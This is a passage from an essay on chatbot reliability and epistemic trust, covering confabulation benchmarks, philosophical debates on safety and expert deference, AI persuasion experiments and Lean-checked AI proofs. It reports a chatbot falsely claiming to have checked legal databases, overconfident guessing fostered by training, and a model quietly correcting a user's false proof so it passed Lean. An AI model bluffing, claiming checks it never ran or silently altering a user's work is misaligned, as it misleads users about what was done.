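The theorem also doesn't show that confabulation is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions from a database and a calculator, output "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. Developers could train chatbots to abstain in the same way. Kalai and colleagues think developers haven't fully done so because of how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and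 the other gives partial credit at most.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model with probability *p* of being right answers, its expected score is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training rewards affect how often models confabulate. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward stopped abstaining and confabulated too much. Several methods that rewarded abstention made the models less accurate. KARL's own method, which adjusts the reward to what the model appears to know, cut one Llama model's confabulation rate by 38.6% on a set of factual questions while slightly improving its accuracy. These results don't show that public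 leaderboards are why companies train their models as they do.

### What the error rates count

How often chatbots confabulate depends a great deal on what one counts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them by division.

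| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini gives slightly more right answers, but it is wrong almost three times as often. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of recall without search, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which is roughly what the last row shows. That measures a model's restraint well, but someone who already has an answer needs the row above, which shows that even the cautious model's answers are wrong more often than right. The test is no guide to everyday questions, and OpenAI notes that some models now get nearly everything on it right.

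Models that are right equally often can differ greatly in how often they make something up instead of declining to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models each described 38.8% of the items correctly, but one gave false descriptions for 30% and the other for nearly 59%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions, which is safe but not much help to the person asking.

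How often a model makes things up also depends on how the question is worded. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The rates for individual open models ranged from about 7% to 73%.

Web search should help, since a model that can look up a birthday needn't guess it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the largest test of assistants that could search. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes accurate answers with poor sources, so it isn't an error rate, though it is often quoted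 as one. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented details.

These were consumer products from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. But *HalluHard* (2026), which tests longer conversations, still found high rates of confabulation. It also found that longer reasoning affects models differently. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned, especially about little-known artworks and research papers, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

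### The argument from safety

Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, thinks that language models can count as generally reliable sources if developers add safeguards such as search, and points out that people make mistakes too. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, is willing to grant the reliability. He argues that trusting these systems still can't give anyone knowledge:

1. It is appropriate to trust a source only if it couldn't easily be wrong.
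2. A source can be right 99% of the time and still be one that could easily be wrong.
3. Generative AI is such a source.
4. A person knows something only if, forming her belief in that way, she couldn't easily have been wrong.
5. So trusting generative AI is not a route to knowledge.

Philosophers call the condition in the fourth step safety. Pritchard explains it with someone dangling from the side of a penthouse. Even if she doesn't fall, she easily could have, unlike someone watching television inside. He then imagines a parachute that opens on 99% of jumps but has a design flaw that makes it *nearly* fail every time. He thinks parachutists carry a second one because the first could easily fail, not because it opens too rarely.

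Lotteries are strong evidence that a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. Suppose you believe your ticket has lost because the odds are bad. You are almost certainly right, but most people would say you don't *know* it has lost until you read the result in a newspaper. Yet a newspaper may well misprint a result more often than a given ticket wins. Pritchard's explanation is that your ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a respected newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

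He supports the claim about generative AI by pointing out that it confabulates, sometimes inventing sources. Human experts make mistakes and sometimes lie, but an expert who makes a mistake is at least trying to be accurate. He says a chatbot shows "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. It gives true answers by default because it imitates people who mostly gave true answers, but it can easily give false ones too.

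Nikolaj Pedersen reached a similar conclusion at UC Irvine's 2026 conference. He argues that many *true* beliefs based on AI also fall short of knowledge, because adversarial examples show that they could easily have been false. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) describes an image classifier that labelled a yellow bus an ostrich after such changes.

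Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. It applies to someone whose only basis for a belief is that an AI produced it. If the woman also reads the leaflet, he allows that she can know.

### Would the argument rule out pharmacists?

The claim that knowledge requires safety is popular but disputed. In an example from Juan Comesaña, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a Halloween party down the left-hand road. The host wants to avoid Michael, so if Judy sees him, she is to give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party. One guest, who nearly came disguised as Michael, asks Judy the way and seems to learn from her where the party is. But he could easily have worn the disguise, and then the same directions from Judy would have been false.

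Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, objects more generally that nobody has any reason to care whether a belief is safely true. We want to be able to get right answers, whatever they turn out to be. The two medicines show the difference. If they are compatible, that is a stable fact of pharmacology, so the woman's belief that they are could hardly have been false, even if she got it by tossing a coin. But she would lack a method that would also have given her the right answer about a dangerous pair. Defenders of safety can include this by looking at the other answers the same method might easily have given, and the argument against chatbots needs to be read that way.

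It is harder to show that chatbots fail this test and pharmacists pass it. Pointing to a chatbot's indifference to the truth isn't enough, because how easily a source goes wrong doesn't depend only on whether it is trying to get things right. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, yet it may be very hard to get a wrong reading from one, while a doctor who cares deeply about accuracy can easily misdiagnose a rare disease.

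Pritchard's evidence of indifference is also weaker than it looks. He points out that a chatbot usually retracts a false answer as soon as a user objects, and takes this to show that the answer wasn't required to be accurate. But a sycophantic chatbot may retract true answers too, so a retraction is little evidence of how the original answer arose. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the stronger claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. This is hard to reconcile with research, cited by Kalai and colleagues, that found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is accurate. Training can use such signals, and a model that abstains on half of a hard test is no longer equally ready to answer every question.

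A better defence of the pharmacist is that if she misremembers an interaction, her software may flag it or a colleague may notice. An encyclopedia has editors. But these protections vary from case to case. Vandalism from an hour ago may remain on a neglected page of an online encyclopedia, whereas somebody would have corrected it on a busy page, so a reader might gain knowledge from the busy page but not from the neglected one. It would therefore be odd to conclude that encyclopedias in general are, or aren't, a source of knowledge. A chatbot that searches and compares several pages before answering has some protection too, and it seems just as odd to give one verdict on all its answers.

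Surroundings can also make a good source unsafe. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* cites a philosophical example in which Barnaby sees a real barn in an area full of barn façades. His belief is true, but he could easily have been looking at a façade. Deepfakes threaten to make beliefs based on genuine videos unsafe in the same way. Anyone who applies the safety condition strictly will therefore have to give up much of what people ordinarily claim to know from the internet.

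Pedersen's adversarial examples also raise the question of what "easily" means. A change of a few pixels is tiny, but that doesn't mean it could easily have happened. Someone usually has to search for the exact change that fools the classifier. If nobody has tampered with a hospital's scans, the possibility of such a change may be as remote as that of someone swapping the pharmacist's reference book for a forgery. We would have more reason to worry if attackers were common.

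Ordinary inputs can also cause errors. Buijsman reports that a classifier which recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. A classifier also labelled an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) stresses that language models also confabulate on harmless inputs, not only under attack. For chatbots, these failures are stronger evidence than the ostrich case, because people rephrase questions and misspell drug names every day.

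We also can't demand that small changes to the input never affect the output. Small steps can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so a classifier that kept the same label after every step would label the cat a dog. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves the related result that four properties of robustness together imply triviality.

### Common questions and obscure ones

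Whether the woman could easily have been wrong depends on what counts as forming her belief in the same way. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines, and it correctly answers 99% of the 900 common ones and 50% of the 100 obscure ones. It gets 941 right, but that overall accuracy of 94.1% is not its accuracy on either kind of question. Of its 59 mistakes, 50 are on the obscure questions.

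If her method is "asking this chatbot about medicines", she could easily have been wrong, because one answer in seventeen is wrong. If it is "asking this chatbot a common question about medicines", the error rate is one in a hundred. If her question is obscure, the answer is about as reliable as a coin toss, and getting a true one is luck on any account of knowledge. So the same chatbot might give knowledge to one user but not to another.

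Buijsman, who focuses on reliability rather than safety, argues for judging a source by how it does on inputs similar to the actual one. No machine-learning system is reliable over every possible input, since most possible images are meaningless static, yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems. He doesn't think describing the user's method more narrowly can account for this. The accounts he examines define her method roughly by the evidence she uses or by how people would naturally describe what she did, and on both, her method is just believing the AI's output. So he keeps the broad method and measures its reliability over a narrower range of cases.

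As with the twins and their two apps, a woman with a common question could then be justified while a woman with an obscure one is not, even if neither knows which kind hers is. But internalists and externalists can agree that a woman is justified if she can tell that her question is common, because she then has both a reliable source and a reason to think it reliable. She doesn't need to be very good at telling. Suppose users classify questions correctly 80% of the time. They label 740 questions common, of which 720 are, and the chatbot answers nearly 98% of the 740 correctly. It answers about 84% of the 260 they label obscure correctly, so they would do well to check those answers elsewhere.

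Pritchard would still object to the remaining 1%, since his parachute also opens 99% of the time. But a chatbot can average 99% in two ways. It may have a 1% chance of answering wrongly each time someone asks any common question. The woman's true answer then depends on a random draw, like a losing lottery ticket, and she could easily have got a false one. Or it may always get the same 99 of every hundred common questions right and the other one wrong, in which case she would have got the true answer however often she asked. Both chatbots score 99% on a test that asks each question once, but only the first is clearly fragile in Pritchard's sense. A researcher can tell them apart by asking each question many times and in many wordings. Pritchard gives no such evidence for common questions, so his argument shows at most that *some* chatbot answers are unsafe.

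### Can users tell which answers to believe?

All this helps the woman only if she can tell a sound answer from a made-up one. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus goes through five tests that people use on claims they find online and argues that most of them don't work on chatbots. His examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, before chatbots routinely searched the web and linked to sources, so some of his conclusions need revising.

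People often believe a claim on the authority of an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, and mentions two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, though it had no access to them. Links make it partly possible again to judge a claim by its source, since a user who opens one can see who wrote the page and whether it supports the answer. Users do need to open them, because the journalists in the broadcasters' study found serious sourcing problems in nearly a third of answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that people won't bother. A search engine returned documents and left the judging to the user, whereas a chatbot gives a finished answer, and they think that adding search makes chatbots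 "more convincing rather than more knowing". That is too pessimistic about systems that retrieve the right page, but for a user who never opens the link, it does only make the answer more convincing.

Chatbots have weakened writing style more than any other test of whether a source is reliable. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people learn a subject's language together with its content, but a language model can learn the language without the content. Giving the model a search tool doesn't fix this, and the links it adds may make things worse by making the answer look more carefully researched.

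An implausible answer still gives you a reason to disbelieve it. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it attributed the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis. Even someone who knows no philosophy can see from the names that something is wrong. But plausibility alone doesn't make an answer worth believing. "You can take these two together" and its opposite are both plausible, and chatbots can present a guess in the same tone as an established fact.

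Another test is to ask about things one already knows and, if the answers are right, to trust the source on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, which is different from the statistical kind.) This works with people because an expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where one's own does, but with chatbots that would be less of a coincidence. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and bad ones about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. Kalai and colleagues' theorem suggests why, since facts that few people have written about are the hardest for a model to learn. A user is also least likely to know those facts already, so her test questions will mostly be about common ones. In the example above, she would measure the 99% accuracy on common facts and learn nothing about the 50% accuracy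 on obscure ones.

Finally, one can consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot several times is little better than asking once. That is right when the answers agree, since they may all be wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three every time, though there is only one. But three different birthdays from three attempts are excellent evidence that the model has no reliable answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that researchers use such inconsistencies to detect confabulation.

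Repeating a question also works much better for some questions than for others. If a model picked birthdays at random, three answers would all match about once in 133,000 times, whereas three random yes-or-no answers would match one time in four. So the woman will learn more by asking several times what happens when people take both medicines, and comparing the details, than by repeating a yes-or-no question.

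### How sure the answer sounds

She might also go by how confident the answer sounds. This would be sensible if the confidence were calibrated, so that answers that sound 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but much less so after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to training with human ratings, which rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. A bluff is also often more specific than an honest answer. For example, a model that is guessing a birthday may output "September 30", where a person who vaguely remembers it would say "some time in autumn".

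Users see the model's words but not those probabilities. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from several models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People consistently overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

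When the researchers reworded the explanations to express uncertainty in line with the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved on both counts. The models are old by now, but the result suggests that the system already contains some of the information the woman needs and that its wording fails to convey it. A chatbot that wrote "I'm not sure" mainly where it was likely to be wrong would help her sort common questions from obscure ones. The same warning on every answer would not help her tell them apart.

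## How can a layperson judge a source that knows more?

Suppose the woman asks a second chatbot about her two medicines, and it tells her not to combine them. She can't believe both chatbots, and she doesn't know enough pharmacology to work out which is right. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. It seems only another doctor could examine the two on medicine, and a doctor wouldn't need their advice.

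Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the problem its modern form. Two supposed experts contradict each other, and a novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use in choosing between them. Default principles such as Burge's don't help, because they entitle her to believe each speaker and she can't believe both. Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the experts' own reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Bell reports that Rico Hauswald calls the version with machines the "subject/2-AI" problem.

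### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks a novice can judge experts by their arguments, interests, biases, and track records, and by how many other experts agree with them and what qualified judges think of them.

The woman can't assess most of the arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. "One of these drugs slows the breakdown of the other" is esoteric for her. "The leaflet warns against this combination" is exoteric, because she can read the leaflet in the box. If the second chatbot cites such a warning and she can't find it there, she has a reason to doubt the rest of the answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* would consider it hopeless for her to settle the pharmacology herself, because training gives experts such an advantage, but checking a leaflet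 is much easier.

*Agreement* is less useful than it looks. Suppose one expert, X, believes that the medicines are compatible, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

A second person's agreement supports a source only if that person is more likely to agree when the source is right than when it is wrong. A guru's devoted follower always agrees with him, whether he is right or wrong, so a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The same is true of someone who copies a source 80% of the time regardless of the truth. But a pharmacist who looks up the trials herself might agree with a source 95% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so her agreement is substantial evidence. Goldman therefore wouldn't side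 with creationists against evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. Chatbots may have learned from the same texts, so someone who gets conflicting answers from two of them can't settle the question just by asking a third.

Goldman calls people who can assess experts *meta-experts*, and he treats degrees and licences as records of their judgements. A chatbot's closest equivalent is an evaluation by pharmacologists. An exam result is weaker evidence of a chatbot's competence than of a person's, since the questions may have been in the chatbot's training text. Popularity is almost no evidence of competence. Goldman distinguishes real experts from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or wrongly. In *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?*, Massaguer Gómez expects people to treat chatbots as reputational experts, especially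 on subjects they don't know.

*Interests* are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If one chatbot belongs to a shop that sells both medicines, the woman has some reason to prefer the other chatbot. But if both companies train their chatbots to please users, this shared bias doesn't help her choose between them. It may also affect any other chatbot she consults.

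Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check some past answers even on a subject she doesn't understand, because a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. A novice can also see that a repaired air conditioner works again, and nobody picks the right repair from countless possible ones by luck.

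The woman would learn little from feeling fine after taking both medicines, so she needs a record that researchers have compiled. She can look for published tests, unlike the juror in Goldman's example, who can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. If she can't find a test that covers both chatbots, and nothing else favours one of them, she isn't justified in believing either. She may still have good reason to *act* on the "no", because she probably has little to lose by waiting until she can see a pharmacist.

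### Why winning an argument is weak evidence

She could also paste each chatbot's answer into the other and compare how well they respond. Goldman allows that such an exchange can inform even a listener who can't follow the details. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never has one, the first probably knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

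How strongly a won argument supports a source's claim depends on how much more often the source wins when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a pharmacist wins 80% of her arguments when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. A listener who starts out undecided should be 80% confident in her claim after she wins. If a more persuasive pharmacist wins 80% of the time when right and 75% when wrong, the listener should be only about 52% confident, since 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 0.52.

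Chatbots can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

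| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later had another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results, and they remained about four points behind.

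In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control chat, while a conversation with a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm raised it by less than 7 pence.

The AI's advantage apparently came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

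Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

These results don't show how often chatbots mislead people about medicines. The models had instructions to persuade, the topics were political, and the "experts" were experts at persuading. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the woman has the same difficulty as the participants, which is that she can't tell true claims from false ones by reading them. An answer with twelve reasons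 may impress her more than an answer with two, and she would do better to count only the reasons she can check. (Some researchers propose formal debates between AIs, whose rules are supposed to give the truth an advantage that it doesn't have in an improvised exchange.)

### Should an authority's judgement replace one's own?

Suppose a published test shows that one of the chatbots is far more reliable than the woman. Linda Zagzebski's theory of authority implies that the woman should then set her own opinion aside. According to Zagzebski, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against it, rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption.

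Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the main argument for preemption is based on track records. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers. Mixing in your own judgement matters only when it changes the answer, and then usually for the worse.

Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have replaced all their own reasons can't notice when an authority has gone wrong. Suppose the chatbot has been right for months and then tells the woman to take forty tablets. Her sense that forty is a lot seems to be the kind of reason she must ignore under preemption. A defender can reply that an absurd answer is evidence that the source is no longer an authority. That is sensible, but it means her own opinions about doses must still count against the source.

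Lackey proposes instead that a layperson treat an expert as an adviser, weighing the expert's opinion together with everything else she knows. Lange defends a similar view of AI. He thinks AI raises the risks of preemption, because a system may give a verdict without reasons or any sign of hesitation. Users may then assume from its good record that it has already considered whatever they know.

The adviser view may lead novices to give their own hunches too much weight. Lange's response is that a user should defer unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. This is quite close to preemption in ordinary cases, but it gives sensible advice to the woman with two conflicting chatbots: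 if they are about equally reliable, she shouldn't defer to either.

### Can a machine be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether Zagzebski's theory could apply to machines, because some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange thinks an authority need only be in a much better position to get the truth and able to help others get it. He argues that because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, we should reject the accounts that require beliefs. But we can observe only that people *use* the systems as authorities, which a defender of those accounts can accept.

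Hauswald redefines authority so that machines can be authorities. In Bell's summary, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the ages of trees. The objection seems right, since an authority should be more than a reliable sign.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy gives a system expertise and obliges people to rely on it. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of intellectual abilities, to argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. A physician might still be obliged to rely on a very accurate system. The father would be unreasonable to ignore a good thermometer, though nobody thinks a thermometer is an expert. Expertise, on Goldman's definition, also requires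 the ability to use what one knows to answer new questions. Researchers can partly test whether a system has that ability.

*AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) compares opaque AI systems with experts, though the comparison doesn't require the systems to be experts. Critics who demand transparent AI usually compare it with ordinary people, whom we expect to explain their decisions in terms most others can follow. Ross points out that we don't expect this of specialists. People reasonably leave their homes because of a hurricane forecast they couldn't have made or checked. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that there may be other ways to show this.

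Ross adapts Hardwig's account of laypeople's dependence on experts to machines. As Bell quotes them, the minimal conditions for deferring to an opaque AI system are roughly:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale at which the system will do it.
2. Transparent models aren't practically capable of doing it.
3. Nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available, given how urgent the task is.

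A system that meets all three conditions is worth considering despite its opacity, but it could still be inaccurate or even useless, so a user also needs evidence that it works. The second condition may also rule out the chatbot for many questions about medicines, because the interaction checker is transparent. If the checker's database contains her pair of medicines, the woman doesn't need to defer to an opaque system. Ross's conditions are a much better fit for a system that finds patterns in scans, at least where no transparent program can find them.

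### When a physician should overrule a better system

Suppose a physician and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 marks on patients' skin are cancerous. The physician is right about 80% of them and the system about 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 720 | 80 |
| Physician wrong | 180 | 20 |

The physician and the system disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If the physician always follows her own judgement, she gets 800 cases right. If she always follows the system, she gets 900. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 850.

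Overruling the system helps a layperson only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. Feeling certain may not be enough. Suppose she is right in 31% of all disagreements, and in 40 of the 100 in which she feels certain. Overruling the system in all 100 would correct 40 mistakes and create 60.

Having information the system lacks can be enough to justify overruling it. Suppose the system has only a photograph to go on, and in 40 of the disagreements the physician knows something relevant that isn't in it, such as that the mark has doubled in size since the spring. If she is right in 32 of these, overruling the system in just those 40 cases corrects 32 mistakes and creates 8. She then gets 924 cases right, more than either she or the system could alone.

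How strong must such information be? If *s* is the system's accuracy and *p* the physician's, the odds that the system is right when they disagree are

*s*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *s*)).

Here that is 0.18 / 0.08, or 2.25 to 1. To justify believing her own diagnosis, the new fact must be more than 2.25 times as probable if she is right as if the system is right. If the system were 98% accurate, the fact would have to be more than 12 times as probable. It must also really be new. If the photograph already shows an irregular edge, and she disagreed because of it, she can't count it again.

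The example also shows what is wrong with preemption for someone who knows a fair amount. When the physician and the system agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the system is right only 69% of the time. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in the system's verdict every time. She would get the same number of diagnoses right, but she wouldn't know which ones to worry about. A physician who is only 69% confident that a mark is harmless should probably order a biopsy even though she accepts the system's verdict. (Real physicians and systems probably find some of the same cases hard, in which case their agreement would be less reassuring than it is here.)

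Preemption works better for the woman with two medicines. If her own guesses are no better than a coin toss, a system with 90% accuracy is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees with it, so she loses nothing by ignoring her guesses. But she may know things about herself that the chatbot doesn't, such as that she has only one kidney. She can't judge how much that matters, so she should add it to her question and ask again rather than overrule the answer herself.

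## Do assisted checks of expert-level answers work?

The woman doesn't know enough pharmacology to say which of her two chatbots is right, but she can look for a warning in the leaflet. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can say offhand which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. That check is conclusive whether the factors came from a professor or from a chatbot that guessed.

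### How much easier is it to check?

Formal proofs are nearly as easy to check as the factors of a number. Finding a proof may take years, but a computer can go through every step. Code is a little harder to check. A programmer can run it, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. A program that counts every fourth year as a leap year gives the right result for 2024, 2025 and 2028, but the wrong one for 2100, which is not a leap year.

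A reader can check whether the articles cited in a literature summary support it, but to find out what the summary left out, she would have to repeat the search. She can't check a forecast until the day comes, and even then a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can score hundreds of forecasts together, but this measures the forecaster's track record, not whether today's forecast is sound. Medical judgements are probably harder still to check, because when a patient recovers after treatment, nobody can observe whether she would have recovered without it.

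Sometimes only one of two opposite answers is easy to check. If a chatbot says that two medicines interact harmfully, it can cite a warning in the leaflet or a published case, and one good citation is enough. No single case could prove that they are compatible, because that means there is no harmful interaction. So the woman can more easily check an answer that the medicines interact than an answer that they are compatible, even though wrongly calling them compatible is the more dangerous mistake.

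### Proofs that a computer checks

Even mathematicians can't always check a proof by reading it. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal spent years on the proof and couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

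Mathematicians now mostly use Lean for this, a language for writing definitions and proofs so exactly that a program can check them. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

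On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that some results without one could contain errors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised fourteen others. A tired referee can miss the kind of sign error that Lean's kernel would catch.

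Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

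### What a Lean check leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If her definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the statement becomes trivial, because every such even number is the sum of two odd ones. The kernel would accept a short proof, and she might wrongly think she had solved the problem. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add new axioms, but a program can search for both.

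A written paper's argument may also differ from the one in its Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who looked only at the successful check would have thought that her own proof was right.

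Bastounis and colleagues found something similar in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. To bound a certain function, the paper uses four more derivatives than the bound covers, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and reaches its weaker bound by another route. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI explains the difference by saying that its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). So mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but someone who reads the paper to learn *why* it is true has less support than the Lean certificate seems to provide.

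Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one short statement.

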